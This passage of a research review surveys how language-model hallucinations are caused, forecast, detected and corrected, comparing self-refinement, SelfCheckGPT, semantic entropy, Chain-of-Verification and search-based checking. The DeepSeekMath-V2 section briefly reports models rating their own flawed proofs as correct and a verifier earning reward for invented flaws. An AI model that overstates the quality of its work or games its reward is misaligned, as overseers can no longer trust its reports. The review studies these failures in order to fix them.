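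Tong and colleagues also sorted the errors by cause. They tested whether the model had the knowledge a question requires, then collected six new answers to the original question. An error is "wrong knowledge" if the model firmly preferred a wrong answer on the knowledge test, and "knowledge deficit" if it had no clear preference. If the model passed the test, the error is "context distraction" when at least five of the six new answers were wrong, and "unstable inference" when two to four were. The table gives percentages of errors and leaves out the few that fit no category.

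| Cause | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong knowledge | 5.4 | 47.6 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Knowledge deficit | 43.0 | 37.4 | 24.0 | 21.0 |
| Context distraction | 34.7 | 11.2 | 57.0 | 47.1 |
| Unstable inference | 15.3 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 20.0 |

Tong and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages across columns because the separate tests differ between benchmarks. Repeated answers should reveal unstable inference most reliably, but it accounts for at most a fifth of the errors in any column. Some knowledge deficits will also produce scattered guesses. Like HalluciBot's counts, context distraction does not directly measure consistent error, because the five or six wrong answers may differ from one another.

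The TriviaQA results do not fit the theory well. Keyword removal is supposed to work best on errors caused by context distraction, yet it achieved its highest AUROC on TriviaQA, where context distraction makes up only 11% of the errors. The classifier must also be using other information, including the original margin between the two candidates, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.762.

### Reasoning, outdated facts and long answers

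Keyword removal is weakest on arithmetic. Its AUROC on GSM8K was between 0.74 and 0.76 for all three models in the study. Tong and colleagues suggest that mistakes in multi-step problems come from many small computations rather than from one misleading word.

Comparing repeated answers works somewhat better. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.79, and a combination of the two methods scored 0.82. Semantic entropy performed at chance, possibly because two written-out solutions seldom entail each other even when they reach the same number. For mathematics, comparing only the final results makes more sense.

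Almost half of the GSM8K errors recurred in at least five of six fresh attempts, although the model had passed the separate test, which removes the story and leaves only the sums. The model could therefore do the calculations, but it may have misunderstood which ones the problem required. Many of these errors are probably systematic misreadings, which resampling cannot fix. Rewording the story might fix them, but the study did not test this.

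Outdated facts, like misconceptions, should produce the same wrong answer however the query is worded. Ganesh and colleagues list outdated information among the causes of persistent error, along with flawed sources and myths, but they don't measure it separately. A model whose training data ends before a new prime minister takes office will probably name the previous one under every wording. A classifier that reads only the query could detect such errors better than disagreement between answers does, because the query may contain words such as "current" or "latest". HalluciBot had little opportunity to learn to use these words, because its training questions came from fixed benchmarks with fixed answers.

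Access to a search engine can make a consistent error unstable. In one Wiki-FACTOR example, Llama 3 8B Instruct usually chose a sentence saying that a bar owner retired in 1992, with a self-consistency of 0.82. When the researchers supplied retrieved documents, the search found the correct year, 1989, for some paraphrases but not others. The model corrected itself only when it had the right document, and its self-consistency fell to 0.45.

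Ganesh and colleagues treat such changes as a new source of inconsistency, which they are for the user. For a forecaster, the disagreement reveals an error that had gone undetected. But disagreement also produces false alarms: in another example, the model had answered correctly every time until paraphrases of a vague passage led the search to unrelated documents.

A single score for a long answer covers many claims, so it can hide an error in one of them. SelfCheckGPT averages its contradiction scores over the sentences of an answer. If the samples completely contradict one sentence in a twelve-sentence biography and none of the others, the average is only 0.08. Finding such errors requires checking the scores for individual sentences.

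SelfCheckGPT nevertheless caught more than 90% of the misaligned biographies in tests by Lee and colleagues. Lee and colleagues mention random sampling and dependence on earlier words as causes of misaligned text, but did not separate these from other causes, so the figure is not specific to slips midway through an answer. SelfCheckGPT also had the finished biography to examine. Trial answers generated beforehand will contain different slips in different places, so they can show that a subject is risky, but not which sentence of the delivered answer will be wrong.

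### Would a second model help?

One way to look for consistent errors is to ask a different model the same question. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) mentions several methods that compare answers across models. For example, if one model makes consistent errors on 10% of questions and a second model answers 60% of those differently, comparing their answers would expose errors on 6% of all questions and miss errors on 4%.

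How well this works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. A second model is more likely to reveal errors peculiar to the first than myths common on the web. Two models trained on the popular account of Rosa Parks, for example, will probably agree on it. Models seem likely to share other errors too, since the probe on Mistral 7B's activations predicted Llama 2's hallucinations almost as well as a probe on Llama 2's own activations.

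A weaker second model will also disagree with many correct answers, and disagreement alone does not show which model is wrong.

### Variation without error

Answers can disagree without any of them being wrong. If a user asks for an example of a desert animal, a good model might answer camel, scorpion and fennec fox on three attempts. The entropy of N equally likely answers is ln N, whether all of them are correct or at most one is.

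Incomplete reference answers could severely distort HalluciBot's labels. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, the model gives each half the time, and the reference lists only one. There is then a 98% chance that at least one of the six answers won't match the reference, so the query will almost certainly be labeled "hallucinatory" even though the model never makes a mistake.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures the effect with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, the first question has a single correct answer. The second, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has several acceptable answers. The third lacks a detail that the user would have to supply. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators checked and often rewrote them.

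The researchers applied 16 uncertainty measures to five models. They scored each measure with the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much the remaining answers improve when a service discards the most uncertain ones. A score of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Measure | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with unclear questions |
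|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

On average, all 16 measures did worse on questions with several correct answers, because they gave good answers high uncertainty scores. For two of the five models, however, some measures did slightly better on these questions. A smaller test on two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, found the same general decline.

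When a question was ambiguous, the models usually settled on one reading and answered with apparent confidence. They almost never asked for clarification. Their uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on ordinary questions they got wrong, so measuring disagreement tends to miss ambiguity.

The size of this second decline depends on the researchers' strict rule of counting every direct answer to an unclear question as an error. They also edited the questions until no reading was clearly more likely than another. Real users' questions often have an obvious default reading, and it is reasonable to answer on that basis.

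Some ambiguous questions do produce several sensible answers, especially when a single word has different meanings. Ilia and Aziz use the example "What is a date?", to which a model might reply with a fruit, a day of the calendar or a romantic meeting. They propose to stop comparing answers with one another and judge each one separately. Their score, ProbAR, is the share of sampled answers that a judge finds adequate:

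ProbAR = (1/N) Σ_n [answer n is adequate]

where the bracket is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if not. Three different but sensible definitions of "date" score 1, while three identical pieces of nonsense score 0. In effect, ProbAR estimates 1 − p_h for a single wording, with a judge in place of the reference answer. A service can calculate it from trial answers, before it delivers anything.

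Ilia and Aziz tested ProbAR with ten sampled answers from each of four OPT models, on ambiguous and unambiguous questions about passages, ambiguous factual questions, and a task that asks for the next word of a text. ProbAR generally ranked answers better than semantic entropy did, but it had no advantage with the 13-billion-parameter model on the factual questions. Answers to those questions varied mostly in phrasing, so there were few answers with different meanings that the judge could accept as adequate. Five samples gave similar results to ten.

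ProbAR also did better on unambiguous questions about passages, and Ilia and Aziz think this is because the judge detected confident errors. In most experiments, the judge was Mistral Nemo, which is newer than the OPT models it assessed. Some of the gain probably came from the judge's greater ability, and might shrink if a model judged its own answers. A judge that has the passage can check an answer against it, but on closed-book questions it can use only what it learned in training. If it learned the same error as the answering model, it will accept all ten wrong answers.

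## What can checking the answer do that a forecast cannot?

A forecast gives one score to a whole query. Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a chemist, and the model writes ten sentences, all true except one that gives the wrong year for her doctorate. A forecast may rightly rate the query as risky, but it can't identify the wrong year because it is made before the model writes the answer. A check on the finished answer can find the false sentence, and can correct it if the checker has access to the right date.

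The finished answer contains evidence about its own quality. For example, the model may have given a year in the answer a low probability, or contradicted it two sentences later. This information is one reason the best query probe tested by Miftakhova and Zaytsev trailed the best post-generation methods in AUROC, by an average of about 4% on SQuAD and 7% on HotpotQA.

Checking can start only after the model has written an answer, and most checks then need several more calls. A check that rewrites answers can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which a forecast cannot do.

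### A model that criticises its own draft

The simplest way to improve an answer is to ask the model that wrote it for a second look. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned this into a loop:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The same model criticises the draft. Worked examples in the prompt encourage criticism that names a particular phrase and suggests a change.
3. The model rewrites the draft, with all earlier drafts and criticisms in view.
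4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model finds nothing more to fix, or for at most four rounds.

Four full rounds of the loop take nine model calls. Across seven tasks, the loop improved scores by about 20 points on average. With GPT-4, the share of chat replies that judges preferred rose from 25% to 75%. On school mathematics, however, no model gained more than 0.2 points. When ChatGPT reviewed its own solutions, it said "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain exceeded five points when an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, which suggests that they could fix some mistakes they could not find themselves.

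Most of the seven tasks concern style or completeness, such as making code more readable, so the 20-point average is weak evidence about false statements. The mathematics result is more relevant to hallucination.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions with definite answers, without outside feedback. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

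| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Some earlier studies had reported large gains because they used the correct answer to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Random guessing with the same help would reach 87.9%, because each question has five options and guessing among the untried ones would correct half of the wrong answers in two rounds.

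Huang and colleagues raised two further objections. First, a fair comparison should allow each method the same number of answers. On GSM8K, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo that used nine responses scored 83.0%, while a vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Second, refinement sometimes makes up for a poor first prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts. A single call with a fuller initial instruction scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

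### Self-correction in newer models

Whether revision helps depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − A)·R − A·H

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35% of its errors and spoiled only 5.4% of its correct answers. It still ended up 1.1 points worse, because it had started with about eight times as many correct answers as wrong ones. For a model that is right 95% of the time and repairs 30% of its errors, revision pays only if it spoils fewer than 1.6% of the correct answers.

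Zhang studied 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the yes-or-no questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. But some gains were large, including one of 27.6 points on the causal test.

The type of task seems to explain much of this variation. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without outside feedback, and all five improved greatly on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. The table gives results for the strongest models in the study, as percentages of questions. The first three tests used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the last used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

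| Test | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAT problems | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard reasoning, open-ended | 80.9 | 82.3 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

The last two gains are not statistically significant. The expert questions, from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, most resemble the closed-book questions that lead models to hallucinate. On these questions, the model often changed its answer and was nearly as likely to make a correct answer wrong as to fix a wrong one.

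*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separated finding an error from fixing it. The researchers gave 34 models 1,000 difficult problems from 11 fields and counted an answer as successful only if it met every item on a checklist that averaged about ten items. After four chances to revise without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate had risen from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%. Gemini reached 75.8% when it could see the checklist and 94.7% when it was told which items it had failed. The researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may reveal part of the solution. Even so, the gap is so wide that failure to notice errors must be a large part of the problem.

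More capable models may not be better at correcting their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors than stronger ones do, because the errors that remain in a strong model are deeper. Data from Stav and colleagues only partly support this. On open-ended reasoning questions, Gemini corrected about 9% of its errors, while the four other models corrected between 14% and 24%. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini corrected 25%, more than three of the other four.

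Revision also can't supply a fact the model never learned. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) found that self-refinement in small reasoning models mainly helps them reach solutions already within their ability.

### Why mathematics became the success story

Self-Refine worked least well on mathematics, but some of the best results of refinement now come from mathematical proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), a model wrote a proof and improved it once. The same model then acted as a verifier, under a separate prompt that told it to examine every step, distinguish errors from gaps in the argument, and not fix anything. The model revised the proof using the verifier's report, and the system accepted a proof only if it passed the verifier five times.

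With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, this system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When the same models picked the best of 32 attempts, they scored between 21% and 38%. The comparison does not control for computation, since the system can run many times on one problem. But an independent group, MathArena, tested the Gemini version on a university competition, and it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

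Training can also improve a model's criticism of its own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof together tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the model on a reward that weighted proof quality at 0.76 and accurate self-assessment at 0.24, so that admitting an error earned a higher reward than hiding it. The trained model's proofs improved with more rounds of revision, up to eight attempts in all.

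The verifier could also hallucinate. In training, it could receive full reward for giving a flawed proof the correct low score, even if it invented the flaws it reported. Shao and colleagues trained a second verifier to check whether the reported flaws existed, and the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The full system required a lot of computation. For each of the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 assessments before the first revision.

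Other work suggests the same. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a separate criticism step raised a small mathematics model's score on Olympiad problems from 44.9% to 47.2%. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, a system built on Gemini Deep Think with separate parts for writing, verifying and revising. Aletheia extended this approach from competitions to research mathematics.

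These successes probably don't carry over to factual questions. A proof contains nearly everything needed to check it, so a careful second reading can expose a bad step. But a model that rereads "She received her doctorate in 1911" will find no evidence for the date in the sentence.

### Comparing an answer with other answers

Consistency checks look for that evidence in the model's other answers. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the delivered answer with several resampled answers. In the version that uses an entailment classifier, the score of sentence i is

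S_i = (1/N) Σ_n P(answer n contradicts sentence i)

where N is the number of new answers. If two of five new biographies give a different year for the chemist's doctorate, that sentence scores about 0.4, while sentences that no new biography contradicts score near zero. The score can therefore locate a doubtful sentence, but it contains no correction.

Semantic entropy also relies on repeated answers, grouped by meaning. Groups can be weighted by the number of answers they contain or, if the service exposes token probabilities, by the total probability of those answers. This gives one score per question, so to check a long answer, a model must first turn each claim into a question, such as "In what year did she receive her doctorate?" With ten claims and five answers per question, the check needs 50 answers.

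A service can use such scores to decide which answers to deliver. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested a method called CoCoA, which combines the probability of the delivered answer y with its disagreement with N other answers:

U = −ln P(y) · (1/N) Σ_n [1 − s(y, y_n)]

where s is a similarity between 0 and 1. They used ten other answers and rescaled U into a confidence score. The table shows what happened when they accepted only answers from Llama 3.2 3B with a confidence above 0.8.

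| Test | Accuracy, all answers (%) | Accuracy, accepted answers (%) | Share accepted (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 79.0 | 90.9 | 32.8 |
| SQuAD | 89.0 | 96.0 | 72.3 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8 | 87.1 | 52.8 |
| GSM8K | 68.0 | 89.2 | 38.8 |

On TriviaQA, the rule held back about 162 of the 196 wrong answers, along with 74 correct ones. Using the other answers made little difference to the ranking on this dataset, since CoCoA's AUROC of 0.841 was the same as that of the answer's probability alone.

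### Checking claims one at a time

Verification tests the claims in an answer directly. One version, Chain-of-Verification, uses only the model that wrote the answer. Stav and colleagues describe it as self-correction that uses structured questions instead of free-form criticism. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers them, and revises the draft where those answers conflict with it. This works best when the draft is hidden while the model answers the questions, since the model may otherwise repeat it. The method can catch a slip in a long text, such as a date given as 1911 when the model correctly answers 1909 if asked for the year separately. If the model consistently gives 1911, the check will confirm the error.

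Search-based verification checks an answer against sources outside the model. A typical system splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, for example by replacing "she" with the person's name, and searches for each one. A language model then judges whether the search results support the claim, contradict it or don't mention it. The system corrects the contradicted claims and removes or marks those without support.

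Checking and rewriting a text with ten claims takes at least ten searches and about twelve model calls: one to split the text, ten to judge the claims and one to rewrite. The judge's errors also add up. If it wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of texts with ten true claims.

RefineBench gives a rough idea of what it costs to have a model judge answers. Using GPT-4.1 to mark Gemini 2.5 Pro's successive drafts against a checklist cost an average of 3.8 cents per problem and took 51 seconds. GPT-4.1 was given the checklist and did no searching, so a fact-check of similar size would probably cost more.

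An example from Shorinwa and colleagues shows how the methods differ. They asked GPT-4o mini about a cookbook by Jamie Feldman, an author who is probably fictional, and the model invented a title. When asked about its confidence, it named *The Jewish Cookbook* instead. This was in effect a round of self-correction, and it replaced one false answer with another.

A forecast might have flagged the question because of the unfamiliar name. Repeated answers would have exposed the guess if the titles varied, but the tests by Lee, Hsu and colleagues showed that models often invent the same thing every time. A web search found no sign of the first book, but it found that the second was a real book by a different author, Leah Koenig. The second result is much stronger evidence of an error, because a book can exist without appearing in search results. The right correction was to withdraw the answer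 and say that no such author could be found, which a system that must always produce a title will never do.

How well a repair works also depends on the kind of error. *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) tested small factual edits to answers about clinical statements. The edits corrected up to 39% of errors in a category that depends on checking facts, but they rarely fixed an answer whose reasoning was wrong throughout.

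### Which checks can catch a consistent error?

Checks that rely on a model's own memory will usually miss a wrong answer that the model repeats under every wording. Self-refinement, SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and Chain-of-Verification without a search all share this weakness with query perturbation. If a model has wrongly learned that Rosa Parks was the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat, the error will appear in its draft, its resampled answers and its replies to verification questions. Running a verifier five times doesn't help either if it makes the same mistake each time.

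Outside evidence can reveal a model's false belief if the evidence is correct and independent of the model. A search can turn up an account of Claudette Colvin's earlier refusal, or ten pages that repeat the myth that Rosa Parks was the first to refuse to give up her bus seat. Formal proof checkers are more dependable. *Ax-Prover* (2025) has a model write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Its verifier lists specific errors and accepts a proof only if no serious error remains and no step contains a placeholder. A language model's false belief doesn't affect that check. However, the check doesn't show whether the formal statement matches the user's intended question, and few everyday questions can be put in this form.

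The table counts model calls beyond the one that writes the delivered answer.

| Method | What it needs | When it acts | Extra model calls | What it can locate | Can it repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluciBot | Query text and format | Before any answer | None | Nothing smaller than the query | No |
| SPUQ, five paraphrases | Text access to the model | Before delivery | 6 | Nothing smaller than the answer | No |
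| Self-Refine | A draft | After the draft | 2 per round | Any flaw the model notices | Yes |
| SelfCheckGPT, five samples | An answer and a classifier | After the answer | 5 | A sentence | No |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | Repeated answers and a classifier | Before or after | 5 per question | A claim, if asked about separately | No |
| Chain-of-Verification, ten questions | A draft | After the draft | About 12 | A claim | Yes |
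| Search-based verification, ten claims | A draft and a search engine | After the draft | About 12, plus searches | A claim | Yes |
| Lean checker | A formal proof | After the proof | None | A line | Only with a model to revise |

### Letting a forecast choose what to verify

Verifying an answer takes more work than forecasting its risk, so a service could use the forecast to decide which answers to verify. Based on HalluciBot's test figures, it would verify about 70% of answers and miss about 17% of the queries labelled "hallucinatory".

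A query that the forecast misses may still get a correct answer, because a query is labeled hallucinatory if even one of its six answers is wrong. In Watson and colleagues' published counts, about 356 of every 1,000 answers in the test set were wrong. The roughly 100 missed queries per 1,000 would produce about 17 wrong answers if each had an error rate of one in six, and about 61 if they were typical of hallucinatory queries. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, since HalluciBot is least accurate on borderline queries. Either is better than checking a random 70% of the answers, which would leave about 107 wrong answers per 1,000 unchecked.

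These figures imply an error rate of 6% to 20% among the unflagged answers. Whether to verify them depends on four other quantities. Let e be the error rate in a group of answers, r the share of wrong answers that verification repairs, b the share of right answers that it spoils, L the cost of delivering a wrong answer and v the cost of verifying one. Verification is worthwhile when

L · [e·r − (1 − e)·b] > v

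Suppose that verifying an answer costs 4 cents, and that verification repairs 70% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. If 10% of the unflagged answers are wrong, about 47% of the flagged ones are. Verifying the flagged answers pays if an error costs more than about 13 cents, and verifying the unflagged ones pays if an error costs more than about 77 cents. The forecast is therefore useful only between those two values. Below that range the service should verify nothing, and above it, as with errors about drug doses, it should verify everything. Even within the range, the forecast saves at most 30% of the verification bill.

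With the same values of r and b, verification spoils more answers than it repairs when fewer than 2.8% of them are wrong. Apart from any savings, a good enough forecast could protect those answers from unnecessary revision. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the error rate in HalluciBot's unflagged group was well above 2.8%, but with a stronger model it might be lower than that.

The service has to write an answer before it can verify it, so the decision whether to verify could also use the answer. Where the service can see the answer's probability, using it takes almost no extra computation. Zhang tested a similar gate, which uses the first answer to decide whether to request a revision. The results varied widely. For Qwen2.5 7B on yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when every answer was revised, and 86.0% with the gate. For a larger Qwen model on the causal test, revising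 every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate blocked the revisions and accuracy stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the records do not establish that the test questions were fully separate from those used to build each gate.

A forecast from the query alone makes more sense for decisions that come before the answer, such as whether to search for sources first, use a stronger model or decline. In those cases, it can save the work of writing a bad answer and checking it.

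### Models that search while they answer

Many assistants now search the web before or during an answer, and their risk of error depends on what they find. Suppose a search returns a good page 90% of the time, and the model then answers wrongly 3% of the time. When the search fails, the model is wrong half the time. The overall error rate is 7.7%, and even the best forecast from the query alone can only give that average. After the search, the service can check the pages and tell whether the risk is nearer 3% or 50%.

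HalluciBot is poorly suited to predicting errors that occur when a search finds the wrong page, because its training questions came either with a passage that contained the answer or with no passage at all. Perturbation can measure this risk, but only if every trial runs its own search, so six trials require six searches instead of one. If all the trials share one set of pages, their answers will probably all repeat any error those pages contain.

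A checker that compares the answer with the pages the model has already read can detect a misquotation, but it too cannot detect a mistake in the source. Catching that mistake requires a second, independent source.

### Comparisons that are still missing

No published experiment appears to compare query perturbation, self-refinement and search-based verification using the same model, questions and budget. Watson and colleagues contrast HalluciBot with methods such as Self-Refine but do not test it against them, and their experiments instead compare different ways of rewriting queries. Zhang compares keeping, revising and gating answers but does not perturb queries. Stav and colleagues leave out voting among repeated answers, the baseline that beat model debate in 2023.

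AUROC would not be enough for such a comparison, because it doesn't measure whether a method corrects wrong answers. The experiment would have to count the wrong answers that reach the user, the correct answers that each method makes wrong or withholds, and all the resources each method uses, including searches. It would also need some questions that the model consistently gets wrong, since search should have its largest advantage on those.
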